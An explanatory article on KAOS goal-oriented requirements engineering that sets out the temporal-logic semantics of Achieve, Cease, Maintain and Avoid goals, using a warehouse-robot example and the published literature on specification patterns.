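# Achieve, Maintain and Avoid goals and their temporal-logic semantics

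## Goals, system behaviours and linear temporal logic

Goal-oriented requirements engineering works out what software must do from the objectives behind it. KAOS, one of its main methods, sorts those objectives by the behaviour they require over time: reaching a condition (Achieve), ending one (Cease), keeping one (Maintain), preventing one (Avoid), or doing as well as possible on some measure (Optimize). Each of the first four names stands for a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about how things change over time. Reading these formulas correctly requires knowing what counts as a goal, what counts as the system, and when a formula is true.

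### Goals and the wider system

A goal is a prescriptive statement about how a system, software and environment together, should behave. In *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, Axel van Lamsweerde gives the example that train doors shall be closed while the train is moving. He contrasts this with a domain property, a fact about the environment that holds whatever anyone builds, such as that a train is moving if and only if its physical speed is not zero. Domain properties include physical laws and also regulations, which prescribe someone's behaviour but which the project has to take as given. People can negotiate a goal, weaken it or replace it with another. They can't do this with a domain property, though they may discover that they stated it incorrectly.

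The word "system" covers more than software because hardly any goal worth stating is about software alone. Keeping a train's doors closed while it moves requires a controller, a speed sensor and a door actuator. Safe transport also requires a driver and passengers who behave sensibly. Van Lamsweerde's 2001 tutorial, *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, makes the same point with a cash machine, where the customer helps achieve the goal of providing cash. KAOS calls any active component responsible for goals an agent, whether it is a person, a device or a program. A component is active if it has some choice of behaviour.

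Analysts split a goal into subgoals until a single agent can take responsibility for each one. A subgoal that falls to the new software is a requirement. A subgoal that falls to an agent in the environment is an expectation, or assumption, and the software cannot enforce it. "Passengers leave the train when the doors are open at their destination" is an expectation. The analyst then owes the client an argument of the form

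R, E, D ⊢ G

which means that the requirements R, together with the expectations E and the domain properties D, are enough to establish the goal G.

An aircraft example from Emmanuel Letier and van Lamsweerde, in *Agent-Based Tactics for Goal-Oriented Requirements Elaboration*, shows how such an argument can fail. The goal is that reverse thrust is enabled when the plane is moving on the runway. The autopilot cannot directly observe that motion, but it receives pulses from a sensor on the wheels, so its requirement is to enable reverse thrust when the pulses are on. Deriving the goal from this requirement also requires assuming that the pulses are on exactly when the wheels turn, and that the wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving on the runway. The second assumption is false when a plane aquaplanes on a wet runway. The autopilot then meets its requirement but the system misses its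 goal, and checking the software alone would not reveal the problem.

### KAOS

Groups at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium and the University of Oregon designed KAOS around 1990. Van Lamsweerde, one of the designers, expands the name as "Keep All Objectives Satisfied"; an alternative expansion is "Knowledge Acquisition in autOmated Specification". A goal in a KAOS model has a name, a definition in plain language and links to other goals, and it may also have a formula. Van Lamsweerde describes a "two-button" method in which the analyst works with diagrams and text by default and uses formal notation only for critical parts. The logic used in the formulas comes largely from Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli's work on temporal logic, extended with Ron Koymans's treatment of real-time deadlines.

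*Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde's 2004 conference keynote, describes about 20 industrial projects, in fields from air traffic control to newspaper production, most of which involved no formal analysis. The models were substantial, and seven of them had between 56 and 640 goals each. Van Lamsweerde reports that the formal patterns helped even when analysts used them informally, because an empty slot in a pattern indicates a missing goal. These figures come from the method's developers, through a spin-off company of their own university, so they are better evidence that experts can use the method than that it works well for others. They do suggest that the category names are useful because an analyst can write "Achieve" or "Avoid" in front of a goal to pick out a temporal formula without having to write one.

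### States, behaviours and operators

The formulas from here on use a constructed example, in which a warehouse robot fetches goods through an aisle where people also work. Seven propositions describe the robot's situation.

| Proposition | True when |
|---|---|
| order | an order has just arrived |
| delivered | the robot delivers the goods |
| staff | there are people in the aisle |
| aisle | the robot is in the aisle |
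| low | the battery is low |
| docked | the robot is at its charging dock |
| charged | the battery is full |

A state gives every variable of the system a value at one moment. For the robot, a state specifies which of the seven propositions are true. A behaviour is an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, …, which the KAOS papers mostly call a "history". Time is discrete, and each step lasts one unit of the smallest time scale in use. Behaviours are infinite because systems such as train controllers and warehouse robots are designed without a last step. For a system that does halt, the usual convention is to repeat the final state forever.

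The notation (H, i) ⊨ P means that formula P is true of behaviour H at position i. A plain proposition is true at position i if it is true in state sᵢ. The connectives "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→) work as in ordinary logic, at that one position. Temporal operators can refer to other positions. Their truth conditions, given below, follow van Lamsweerde and Letier's *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*.

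| Formula | Reading | True at position i when |
|---|---|---|
| ○P | next | P is true at position i + 1 |
| □P | always | P is true at every position j ≥ i |
| ◊P | eventually | P is true at some position j ≥ i |
| P U Q | P until Q | Q is true at some j ≥ i, and P is true at every k with i ≤ k < j |
| P W Q | P unless Q | P U Q is true at i, or □P is true at i |
| ◊≤d P | within d | P is true at some j ≥ i with dist(i, j) ≤ d |
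| □≤d P | for the next d | P is true at every j ≥ i with dist(i, j) ≤ d |

The distance dist(i, j) is the number of steps from i to j multiplied by the length of a step. A deadline can therefore be given in seconds or minutes, provided it is a whole number of steps. If no position is given, it is 0, so H ⊨ P means (H, 0) ⊨ P. KAOS also has corresponding operators for the past, such as • for the previous state, but the basic goal patterns do not use them.

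Here is one possible behaviour of the robot. Propositions missing from a row are false there.

| Position | True propositions |
|---|---|
| 0 | docked, charged |
| 1 | docked, charged, order |
| 2 | aisle |
| 3 | aisle, staff |
| 4 | delivered, low |
| 5 | docked, low |
| 6 and every later position | docked, charged |

At position 0, ○order is true because the order arrives at position 1. The formula ◊delivered is true at positions 0 to 4 and false from position 5 onwards. It is still true at position 4, when the delivery happens, because "eventually" includes the present but not the past. The formula □docked is false at position 0 and true at position 5, because the robot stays docked from then on.

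Each step lasts one second. At position 1, when the order arrives, ◊≤3 delivered is true and ◊≤2 delivered is false, because the goods are delivered three seconds later. At position 2, □≤1 aisle is true and □≤2 aisle is false.

"Until" (U) requires its second condition to occur eventually, whereas "unless" (W) does not. At position 4, low U docked is true because the battery is low at 4 and the robot is docked at 5. The formula is also true at position 0, where the battery is full, because docked already holds there and so low doesn't have to hold at all. At position 5, docked W order is true because the robot stays docked forever, but docked U order is false because no second order ever arrives. English speakers use "until" more loosely, and someone who says "stay in the dock until an order comes" may well not mean that an order will come.

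### The arrow that hides an "always"

KAOS formulas use two arrows. The thin one, P → Q, is ordinary implication at a single position. The thick one is a shorthand:

P ⇒ Q means □(P → Q)

so Q has to hold at every position where P holds. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call it strong implication and point out that each use of it contains an implicit outer □. Many mathematical texts use the thick arrow for ordinary implication, so a newcomer can easily read straight past the □.

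Suppose the robot's goal is to deliver within two seconds of an order. With the thin arrow, order → ◊≤2 delivered is true of the robot's behaviour, because the formula concerns only position 0, where there is no order. With the thick arrow, order ⇒ ◊≤2 delivered is false, because there is an order at position 1 and the goods take three seconds to arrive. A reader who confuses the arrows would accept a robot that delivers late, or even one that ignores every order after position 0.

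The negation of P ⇒ Q also changes, to ◊(P ∧ ¬Q), which means that at some time P holds and Q does not. It does not mean that P always excludes Q, so one late delivery violates the delivery goal even if all the others are on time. A behaviour in which no order ever arrives satisfies the goal trivially.

### When a system satisfies a goal

A formula is true or false of each behaviour, so a goal with a formula divides all conceivable behaviours into those it allows and those it rules out. The system satisfies the goal when every behaviour the system can produce is among the allowed ones:

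Beh(system) ⊆ Beh(goal)

Van Lamsweerde uses this definition for every goal that a system behaviour either satisfies or violates. It excludes "soft" goals, which only express a preference between behaviours.

The goal staff ⇒ ¬aisle requires the robot to stay out of the aisle whenever people are in it. The behaviour above breaks this goal at position 3. If the warehouse can produce that behaviour at all, it does not satisfy the goal, however unlikely the behaviour is and even if a thousand test runs pass without it. This strictness has caused difficulty in practice. The 2004 keynote lists, among the problems that came up in several projects, the lack of a simple and precise way to reason about goals that hold only in some percentage of cases.

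The set on the left contains the behaviours of the whole system. In the example, the robot was in the aisle first and people then walked in. A locked gate would remove that behaviour, and so would a rule for the staff (if they follow it) or a robot that enters the aisle only when the warehouse is closed. The definition requires only that the bad behaviour no longer be possible, whichever agent prevents it.

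A self-contradictory specification satisfies every goal, because it allows no behaviours and the empty set is a subset of every set. KAOS prevents this by separately requiring the subgoals that replace a goal to be consistent with one another and with the domain properties. Consistency alone does not make a design useful. A robot that never leaves its dock satisfies staff ⇒ ¬aisle, and only a further goal such as order ⇒ ◊delivered rules it out.

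### Adding goals one at a time

Specifications grow piecemeal, and rechecking all earlier results after each addition would be tedious. Whether this is necessary depends on the specification language's default assumptions about change. In *Deriving Operational Software Specifications from System Goals*, Letier and van Lamsweerde distinguish two conventions. A generative semantics forbids every change that the specification doesn't explicitly require, while a pruning semantics, which KAOS uses, allows every change that the specification doesn't explicitly forbid.

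Their example is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding. The goal is that when the high-water flag is on, the pump switch is on in the next state. Suppose the analyst has described only one operation, switching the pump on, and has made it obligatory whenever the flag is on and the switch is off. Under the generative convention, the goal follows, because the model has no operation for switching the pump off and so the switch can never go from on to off. If a colleague later adds a switch-off operation to serve another goal, the pump can stop while the water is high. The original proof then no longer holds, even though the switch-on operation hasn't changed.

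Under pruning, the proof initially fails because the switch can go off at any time unless something forbids it. The analyst therefore has to add the missing restriction that the switch must not go off while the flag is on. Anything added to the model after that can only remove behaviours. The behaviours that two goals both allow are the intersection of their two sets, so if the system's behaviours already lie inside the first goal's set, removing some for the sake of a second goal leaves the rest inside it. This also holds for a positive-sounding goal like order ⇒ ◊delivered, which excludes the behaviours in which some order is never delivered.

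Pruning creates the frame problem, the need to state everything that does not change. If everything that is not forbidden is allowed, switching the pump on might also turn off the methane alarm. KAOS has two built-in rules that spare analysts this work. First, an operation can change only its declared output variables. Second, any change that fits an operation's before-and-after description counts as an application of that operation. Under the second rule, if someone later adds another operation that also turns the mine's pump off, the restriction on switching off applies to it automatically.

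Goals can still conflict despite pruning. Suppose the robot must dock within a minute of its battery running low, and the only route to the dock runs through the aisle. If people stay in the aisle longer than that, the robot must violate either the docking goal or staff ⇒ ¬aisle. Both goals are reasonable, and adding either to the model would not have invalidated any earlier proof. KAOS has a consistency rule that catches such conflicts at the level of operations: whenever an operation is obligatory and possible, it must also be permitted. Letier and van Lamsweerde trace violations of this rule to conflicts between goals and advise resolving them at the goal level, for instance by giving the robot a longer deadline or a second route to the dock.

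## The goal categories and how analysts use them

Dardenne, van Lamsweerde and Fickas proposed the five KAOS categories in 1993, in *Goal-Directed Requirements Acquisition*. They grouped the categories by their effect on behaviour. Achieve and Cease goals generate behaviour, Maintain and Avoid goals restrict it, and Optimize goals compare behaviours. Van Lamsweerde later applied the categories to the automatic train control system of the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit network. The Maintain, Avoid and Optimize examples below come from that case study. TrainProgress comes from a simpler train control system, which he uses to show how goals are split, and the Cease example is invented.

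| Category | Example | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve | TrainProgress | A train on one block of track eventually reaches the next block. |
| Cease | TrainOnBlock | A train that has entered a block eventually leaves it. |
| Maintain | TrackSegmentSpeedLimit | A train stays within the speed limit of the track it is on. |
| Avoid | TrainEnteringClosedGate | A train never enters a closed gate. |
| Optimize | DistanceBetweenTrains | Trains run as close together as possible. |

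"Generate" is slightly misleading, since an Achieve goal, like any goal with a KAOS formula, only rules behaviours out. A railway where no train ever moves breaks no speed limit, but it fails TrainProgress. The practical difference is that to meet TrainProgress, somebody has to design something that makes the trains move, whereas the speed limit only constrains how they move. The distinction isn't absolute, since some Maintain goals also take constant work. A mine, for example, stays dry only as long as something pumps the water out.

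Analysts use an Optimize goal to compare behaviours, not to divide them into allowed and forbidden ones. If the goal is to minimise the distance between trains, a timetable with shorter gaps is better than one with longer gaps, but neither violates the goal.

Maintain and Avoid differ by a negation, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of phrasing. In the railway's own document, a train must "never get so close" to the one in front that it would hit it if the front train stopped suddenly. Van Lamsweerde turns this into a Maintain goal, which requires the gap to always exceed the worst-case stopping distance. He then asks why the gap matters and arrives at the parent goal, which he words as Avoid[TrainCollision].

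### Keywords in place of formulas

In a KAOS model, the keyword Achieve, Maintain or Avoid comes before a short name, as in Achieve[TrainProgress]. Each keyword stands for a temporal pattern, and the analyst can write the pattern's conditions in plain language. An Achieve goal has a trigger condition C and a target condition T, and a Maintain or Avoid goal may also have a release condition N that ends the requirement.

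An analyst who picks a keyword settles questions that ordinary prose leaves open. Suppose a station manager asks for the platform lights to be on when a train arrives. An Achieve goal would allow the lights to come on some time after the train arrives, while a Maintain goal would require them to be on whenever a train is at the platform. The manager almost certainly wants the Maintain goal, but a programmer who reads the request as "on arrival, switch on the lights" will build something closer to the Achieve goal.

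The verbs in a client's documents are only a rough guide to the right keyword, so the analyst still has to ask what should happen over time. Regev and Wegmann (2005), in *Where do Goals Come from*, reproduce the verb lists from Antón's Goal-Based Requirements Analysis Method (GBRAM). GBRAM has only achievement and maintenance goals, and it counts avoidance as maintenance. "Improve" and "increase" are on the achievement list, although neither specifies a state in which the work is finished, and in KAOS they would often indicate an Optimize goal. "Provide" is on the maintenance list, although a cash machine provides cash to each customer once.

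Keywords also let analysts reuse existing proofs. KAOS has a library of patterns for splitting goals into subgoals. The patterns have already been proved correct, so the analyst only has to match a case to a pattern. For example, an analyst might split TrainProgress into one subgoal requiring that the signal for the next block eventually turns to "go", and another requiring that a train with a "go" signal ahead of it eventually moves on. The matching pattern includes a third subgoal that is easy to miss. Van Lamsweerde uses Maintain[TrainWaiting] here, which requires a train to stay on its block unless it reaches the next one. Without this subgoal, the train could leave for a siding before the signal changes, and neither of the other subgoals would then require it to reach the next block.

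Analysts can derive conditions on individual operations from a Maintain goal. For example, van Lamsweerde takes the goal that the doors are closed while the train moves and derives that they must be closed both before and after the operation "move".

### Functional, safety and soft goals

Requirements engineers also classify goals as functional or non-functional, a distinction that has nothing to do with time. A functional goal concerns a service, while a non-functional goal concerns a quality such as security, performance or usability. A Maintain goal can be functional and an Achieve goal can be non-functional, although GBRAM comes close to equating Achieve with functional and Maintain with non-functional. Van Lamsweerde's train control examples include both cases. TrainWaiting is a Maintain goal, but it is part of the basic service of moving trains along the line. Delivering acceleration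 commands on time is a matter of performance, but it requires something to happen, so it is an Achieve goal with a deadline.

*Analysis of KAOS Meta-model* (Matulevičius and Heymans, 2005) reconstructs the KAOS modelling language from two of its defining documents and separates a goal's temporal pattern from its category. The categories include satisfaction goals, which serve an agent's wishes; accuracy goals, which concern whether an agent's beliefs about its environment are correct; and safety goals, which concern avoiding hazardous states.

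"Safety" has different meanings in KAOS and in logic. A KAOS safety goal is about hazards, while a safety property in logic is a property whose every violation is already certain after some finite part of the behaviour, whether or not there is any danger. For example, "the ticket machine never gives change in foreign coins" is a safety property, though nobody is at risk. "After a fire alarm, the train eventually stops at a station" is a KAOS safety goal but not a safety property, because however long the train has kept going, it might still stop later.

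A goal is soft if nobody can clearly establish whether it has been satisfied. The 1993 taxonomy ties Optimize goals to soft targets, but goals can be soft for different reasons. In the railway model, keeping trains "as close as possible" is a soft goal because no specific distance counts as reaching it, even though the distance can be measured in metres. "Safe transport" is also soft, but it lacks an agreed measure until someone defines one. Analysts handle both goals by comparison, linking soft goals with labels that range from strong support to strong conflict and using these links to choose between alternative designs.

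Soft goals usually need hard goals alongside them. If the only goal were to minimise the distance between trains, the ideal distance would be zero. The Maintain goal about stopping distance sets a minimum distance.

The language is vague about some of this. Matulevičius and Heymans could not determine whether a soft goal may have a temporal pattern, and left the question for future research. They also noted that Cease lacks a notation, and found no statement of whether the list of Achieve, Cease, Maintain and Avoid is meant to be complete.

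### How many specifications fit

The best evidence on completeness comes from outside KAOS, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett. They wanted to know what properties people state in practice when they use finite-state verification tools, which automatically check a finite model of a system against a stated property. They collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, including published papers, other researchers, mailing lists and student projects, for systems ranging from hardware protocols to avionics and databases. They compared each specification by hand with their own eight patterns, and 511 (92%) fitted one.

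Dwyer and colleagues did not use the KAOS keywords, but their most common patterns correspond to them closely.

| Pattern | Requirement | Number | Share | KAOS keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Q always follows P | 245 | 44% | Achieve, or Cease if Q is the end of a condition |
| Universality | P holds throughout | 119 | 21% | Maintain |
| Absence | P never occurs | 85 | 15% | Avoid |
| Existence | P occurs at some point | 26 | 5% | Achieve, triggered at the start |
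| Precedence | P occurs only if Q came first | 26 | 5% | none of its own |
| Chains and bounded existence | several events occur in order, or one event a set number of times | 10 | 2% | none |
| No pattern | | 44 | 8% | none |

The four patterns with a direct counterpart in KAOS account for 475 specifications, or 86%. Precedence is the most important of the rest. A warehouse robot that delivers after every order could also deliver goods that nobody ordered without violating the Achieve goal. Forbidding this requires a precedence property, under which no delivery comes before an order. KAOS can express it as an Avoid goal with a release condition (avoid delivering unless an order has arrived), but has no keyword to remind the analyst to consider it. Even with this property, a single order would permit any number of deliveries, since precedence does not match events one to one.

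Counting has no keyword either. Dwyer and colleagues give the example of a lift that may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors. In LTL this becomes a formula with several nested "until" operators, which is hard to read and harder to write correctly. KAOS does include deadlines, which the original eight patterns do not. According to *Expressing Specification Patterns with TILCO*, Konrad and Cheng extended the patterns in 2005 to logics with quantitative time.

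The 92% is probably somewhat too high. The authors, their collaborators and their students wrote 304 of the 555 specifications, and 139 of those date from after the pattern system existed. All 139 fitted, as expected, and leaving them out lowers the share to 89%. The authors also counted as matches 49 specifications that fitted only new variants of Response, which they added to the system because of the survey. If these 49 are counted as non-matches, the share of all 555 falls to 83%. But the four largest groups (Response, Universality, Absence and "no pattern") ranked in the same order among the 251 specifications by outsiders, and the outsiders' specifications fell outside the patterns less often. So the main finding, that a handful of patterns covers most of what people write, looks solid.

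The match with KAOS is looser than the table suggests, because thirteen of the specifications under Universality required something to happen infinitely often, which is closer to an Achieve goal whose trigger always holds.

The property specification patterns project's *Survey of Property Specifications* is limited more by its call in spring 1998, which was for requirements that existing verification tools might check. Nobody would have submitted a goal such as "run the trains as close together as possible", so the survey doesn't show how common Optimize goals and soft goals are. Dwyer and colleagues also didn't test whether patterns help people write specifications faster or with fewer mistakes. They believed that patterns do, but had only anecdotal evidence, mostly from teaching.

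### Goals as regulation

Regev and Wegmann object that methods such as KAOS list kinds of goals without explaining how they are related. In GBRAM, for instance, achievement goals should comply with maintenance goals, but the relationship remains vague. Regev and Wegmann derive both kinds from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. On their account, an organisation survives by keeping certain variables, such as profits or reputation, in a fairly stable state, which they call a norm. When the organisation believes a variable has drifted past some threshold, or soon will, it either acts to bring the variable back or changes the norm. A maintenance goal is a norm, and an achievement goal is the action that restores or revises one. Many soft goals, such as "happy customers", are also norms.

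This fits some goals very well. For example, a robot goes to its dock because it has to keep its battery charged. Regev and Wegmann recommend asking which norm each achievement goal protects, which seems a good way to find unstated Maintain goals. Their theory also accounts for the mine pump, since keeping anything constant in a changing environment takes action.

The theory works less well as a general account of the two categories. TrainWaiting is a Maintain goal that exists only to help trains progress, so the Maintain goal is not always the more fundamental one. TrainProgress doesn't obviously restore anything. One could invent a norm for it, such as "no train is waiting to move", but any Achieve goal could be turned into regulation this way, and the theory would then explain very little.

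The more serious problem is that regulation allows lapses and a Maintain goal does not. A thermostat that switches the heating on when the room falls below 19 degrees violates the goal of maintaining at least 19 degrees. If the heating works, it satisfies the Achieve goal that whenever the room is too cold, it eventually warms up. Regev and Wegmann's definition also covers a system that acts before the threshold is crossed, which could satisfy the Maintain goal, but it groups both cases together. The difference hardly matters for room temperature, but it matters a great deal for train collisions, because no later action can undo a crash. An analyst who accepts their account of where goals come from therefore still has to decide, for each norm, whether a lapse is acceptable.

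### KAOS in tools built on language models

KAOS has reappeared in requirements tools built on large language models, which mainly use its goal tree. In *QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents negotiate requirements from a project description, each arguing for one quality such as safety or efficiency. The software arranges the results in a hierarchy of strategic, tactical and operational goals and checks it for cycles. Each goal has an identifier, a description, a quality, a level and a rationale, but no field for an Achieve, Maintain or Avoid keyword or a temporal formula.

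*ArgRE* (2026), by Cheng, Kim and colleagues, adds formal rules for deciding which requirements survive the negotiation. It gives KAOS's temporal-logic annotations as one reason for choosing the method, but its structural checks cover missing fields, cycles, incomplete refinements and broken links, and do not evaluate temporal formulas. In its running example, a self-driving car must combine its sensor data within 30 milliseconds in at least 99% of cases. An Achieve goal with a deadline could express the 30-millisecond limit, but none of the keywords can express the 99%. Industrial users of KAOS had the same difficulty with percentages two decades earlier.

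## Temporal formulas for Achieve, Cease, Maintain and Avoid

In 2002, Letier and van Lamsweerde set out the temporal formulas for Achieve, Cease, Maintain and Avoid, which use a trigger condition C, a target condition T and a release condition N.

| Category | Patterns | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Achieve | C ⇒ ◊T, or C ⇒ ◊≤d T | order ⇒ ◊delivered |
| Cease | C ⇒ ◊¬T, or C ⇒ ◊≤d ¬T | aisle ⇒ ◊¬aisle |
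| Maintain | C ⇒ T, or C ⇒ T W N | low ⇒ docked W charged |
| Avoid | C ⇒ ¬T, or C ⇒ ¬T W N | staff ⇒ ¬aisle |

The operator W ("unless") binds more tightly than the arrow. The Maintain example therefore means that whenever the battery is low, the robot is docked from then on unless the battery becomes full.

Cease and Avoid are the Achieve and Maintain patterns with T negated. Achieve is C ⇒ ◊T and Cease is C ⇒ ◊¬T, while Maintain is C ⇒ T W N and Avoid is C ⇒ ¬T W N. Since two negations cancel, replacing T with ¬T also turns Cease back into Achieve and Avoid back into Maintain.

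Negating an Achieve goal, C ⇒ ◊T, gives ◊(C ∧ □¬T), which contains the □ found in Maintain goals. The Achieve goal therefore fails exactly when the trigger C holds at some point and the target T is false from then on. Negating only the target doesn't produce a Maintain goal, because it leaves the ◊ in place.

In C ⇒ ¬T W N, the negation covers only T. The goal low ⇒ ¬aisle W charged requires a robot with a low battery to stay out of the aisle unless the battery becomes full. The formula low ⇒ ¬(aisle W charged) would instead let the robot enter the aisle with a low battery, as long as it came out at some point before charging.

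### Variants of the patterns

Letier and van Lamsweerde also arrange a larger set of patterns in a taxonomy. One formula in it uses the past operator ●, which means "in the previous state".

| Branch | Name | Formula | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve | Unbounded | C ⇒ ◊T | T holds now or later |
| Achieve | Bounded | C ⇒ ◊≤d T | T holds within d |
| Achieve | Immediate | C ⇒ ○T | T holds in the next state |
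| Maintain/Avoid | Global invariance | C ⇒ T | T holds in every state where C holds |
| Maintain/Avoid | "After" invariance | C ⇒ □T | T holds from C onwards, for good |
| Maintain/Avoid | "InBetween" invariance | C ⇒ T W N | T holds from C onwards unless N occurs |
| Maintain/Avoid | Transition invariance | T ⇒ ●C | T holds only directly after a state where C held |

The global, "after" and "in-between" invariances are all cases of C ⇒ T W N with different release conditions N. If N can never be true, T must hold forever once C holds, and the formula becomes C ⇒ □T. If N is ¬C, T is required only while C holds, and the formula becomes C ⇒ T. For example, "stay out of the aisle when people are in it" is the same goal as "once people are in the aisle, stay out unless they leave". An analyst choosing between the three therefore has to decide when the requirement ends.

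The immediate pattern C ⇒ ○T is stricter than a deadline of one step. If each step lasts one second, C ⇒ ◊≤1 T allows T to hold either now or in the next state. If a pump is running when the high-water flag comes on but stops a second later, it satisfies the deadline version for that state but violates the immediate one.

The formula C ⇒ ○T makes the trigger C sufficient for the target T one step later, while T ⇒ ●C makes C necessary one step before T. For example, order ⇒ ○aisle requires the robot to be in the aisle one step after every order, while aisle ⇒ ●order allows it there only one step after an order. Position 0 has no previous state, so by the usual convention ●C is false there, and T ⇒ ●C then requires T to be false too.

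### A second behaviour of the robot

The following behaviour contains two orders but only one delivery. As before, each step lasts one second, and propositions missing from a row are false.

| Position | True propositions |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 1 | order |
| 2 | staff |
| 3 | staff, aisle |
| 4 | order |
| 5 | none |
| 6 | delivered |
| 7 and every later position | low, docked |

From position 7 the robot sits in its dock with a low battery, and the battery never becomes full. Perhaps the charger is broken.

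| Goal | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| order ⇒ ◊delivered | holds | the delivery at 6 comes after both orders |
| order ⇒ ◊≤3 delivered | fails | the first order waits five seconds |
| aisle ⇒ ◊¬aisle | holds | the robot is out of the aisle at 4 |
| staff ⇒ ¬aisle | fails | the robot and people are in the aisle at 3 |
| low ⇒ docked W charged | holds | the robot stays docked forever |
| low ⇒ docked U charged | fails | the battery never becomes full |

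### What an Achieve goal leaves open

The formula order ⇒ ◊delivered holds even though there are two orders and only one delivery. It requires a delivery at or after each order, and the delivery at position 6 comes after both. The formula does not match deliveries to orders.

The usual remedy is to name the individual things involved. If o ranges over orders, the goal "for every o, placed(o) ⇒ ◊delivered(o)" requires each placed order to be delivered eventually. Most goals in the KAOS papers have this form, with variables for trains, blocks of track or pumps.

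Van Lamsweerde and Letier give a goal for an ambulance service that requires an ambulance for every incident about which staff have responded to a call. If ten people call about one crash, the goal sensibly requires only one ambulance. But because the formula only requires that some suitable ambulance exists for each incident, on its own it would also allow the service to assign the same ambulance to two incidents at once. Another part of the model has to exclude this, such as a rule that an ambulance attends at most one incident at a time.

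The target may also already hold when the trigger occurs, since "eventually" includes the present. This is harmless for low ⇒ ◊docked, because a robot whose battery runs low in the dock is already where it should be. It can be a problem for deliveries, because if a new order arrived at position 6, the delivery then in progress would count as the response to it. The formula order ⇒ ○◊delivered instead requires delivered to hold in the next state or later.

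That repair works because a delivery lasts for only one state. If the target can persist, as "there are goods on the shelf" can, goods left over from yesterday would satisfy the goal simply by still being there a second later. In van Lamsweerde's 2007 notation, @P means that P holds now but did not hold in the previous state. The goal C ⇒ ○◊@T therefore requires T to become true at some point after the trigger.

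An Achieve goal doesn't require the target to last, either. If T should eventually hold for good, the formula is C ⇒ ◊□T. If T should hold again and again without end, it is C ⇒ □◊T. The order of the two operators makes the difference:

- ◊□T is true if there is some position from which T holds at every position.
- □◊T is true if, after every position, there is another at which T holds.

The robot's behaviour satisfies ◊□docked, because the robot is docked from position 7 onwards. A robot that leaves its dock and returns every hour satisfies □◊docked but not ◊□docked. Anything that satisfies ◊□T also satisfies □◊T, so ◊□T is the stronger requirement, but it is usually the wrong one for a robot that is supposed to keep working.

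An Achieve goal whose trigger is always true also gives the weaker formula, □◊T, because the thick arrow in true ⇒ ◊T contains an "always". An analyst who requires T only once must therefore write ◊T or use a trigger that is true only at the start.

Finally, an Achieve goal holds vacuously if its trigger never occurs. This is reasonable for a fire alarm, which shouldn't count as defective just because there was no fire. But the system can sometimes influence the trigger. If a warehouse closes its order desk, or its robot blocks the desk's door, the warehouse satisfies order ⇒ ◊delivered from then on. If orders should keep arriving, the analyst needs a separate goal, such as □◊order.

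Maintain and Avoid goals with a trigger can hold vacuously in the same way. A robot that charges early enough that its battery never runs low satisfies low ⇒ docked W charged because low is never true. The owner would probably like this best, so a vacuously satisfied goal isn't necessarily a mistake, but someone has to check why the trigger never occurred.

### Deadlines

Without a deadline, an Achieve goal can be met after any finite delay. The delivery goal would still hold if the goods arrived a century later. The bounded operators that fix this go back to Koymans's *Specifying Real-Time Properties with Metric Temporal Logic* (1990). KAOS adopts his idea of adding a measure of the distance between moments to temporal logic, which otherwise records only their order.

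The ambulance goal requires the service to mobilise an ambulance within three minutes of the response to a call. The ambulance must have been available and no more than 11 minutes away in the state before mobilisation. Only the three-minute limit is a deadline, expressed by the operator ◊≤3m. The 11-minute limit is part of the target and restricts which ambulances qualify. An ambulance that then gets stuck in traffic and takes half an hour still satisfies the goal, because the formula sets no condition on what happens after mobilisation.

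The target needs a ● because its condition applies to the ambulance just before the dispatcher chose it. An ambulance presumably stops being available when it is mobilised, so a goal requiring it to be mobilised and available in the same state could not be satisfied. The goal's plain-language definition requires mobilisation in less than three minutes, while the formula also allows exactly three.

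Some deadlines also have a lower limit. In *Transforming Timing Diagrams into KAOS*, Joochim and Poppleton translate a graphical notation for timing requirements into goals for a lift. One goal requires the lift to be stopped at a requested floor between five and ten seconds after the floor sensor comes on. They attach this interval to the ◊ operator.

On the ordinary reading of ◊, the formula only requires the lift to be stopped at some moment within the interval, so a lift that stops after two seconds and stands still for the next ten also satisfies it. If stopping early is a problem, the lower limit needs a separate Avoid goal stating that the lift is not stopped during the first five seconds.

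Joochim and Poppleton combine this goal with another, which requires the door to open between one and five seconds after the lift stops. They derive the parent goal that the door eventually opens after the sensor comes on, leaving out the time limits because the subgoals already contain them. The parent therefore allows any delay, although the subgoals together guarantee an open door within 15 seconds, provided the request is still registered when the lift stops.

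A deadline can also lapse. Ellis, Klinge and colleagues (2017), in *Runtime Fault Detection in Programmed Molecular Systems*, used KAOS to design a molecular watchdog timer, a chemical device that raises an alarm when another molecular system stops sending a regular signal. One of its Achieve goals is, in essence,

threshold ⇒ ◊≤w (alarm ∨ ¬threshold)

where "threshold" is the condition that calls for an alarm. The target is "alarm, or the threshold condition has gone". If the condition disappears before the time limit w, the device owes no alarm. An ordinary bounded Achieve goal would require one anyway, even if everything had returned to normal in the meantime.

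The full formula uses continuous stochastic logic, which attaches probabilities to temporal claims. It requires the response within the time limit with a probability of at least 1 − η, where η is a small permitted chance of failure. Industrial users of KAOS couldn't express this kind of percentage. Ellis and colleagues needed it because chemical reactions are random, and a solution may contain more than 10¹⁰ molecular components, some of which will almost certainly fail. The formula still follows the Achieve pattern, with a trigger, a target and a deadline in their usual places.

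### Keeping a condition and releasing it

Maintain and Avoid goals have less room for delay. The goal staff ⇒ ¬aisle fails at position 3, and nothing the robot does afterwards can repair it. (Some agent programming languages use "maintenance goal" for a condition that the agent restores after a lapse, which is a different requirement.)

Doing nothing satisfies a goal when the target holds without anyone's effort. This is often true of Avoid goals, as with a robot that never leaves its dock, but less often true of Maintain goals. A robot that stands idle outside its dock while its battery runs down violates low ⇒ docked at the first state in which the battery is low.

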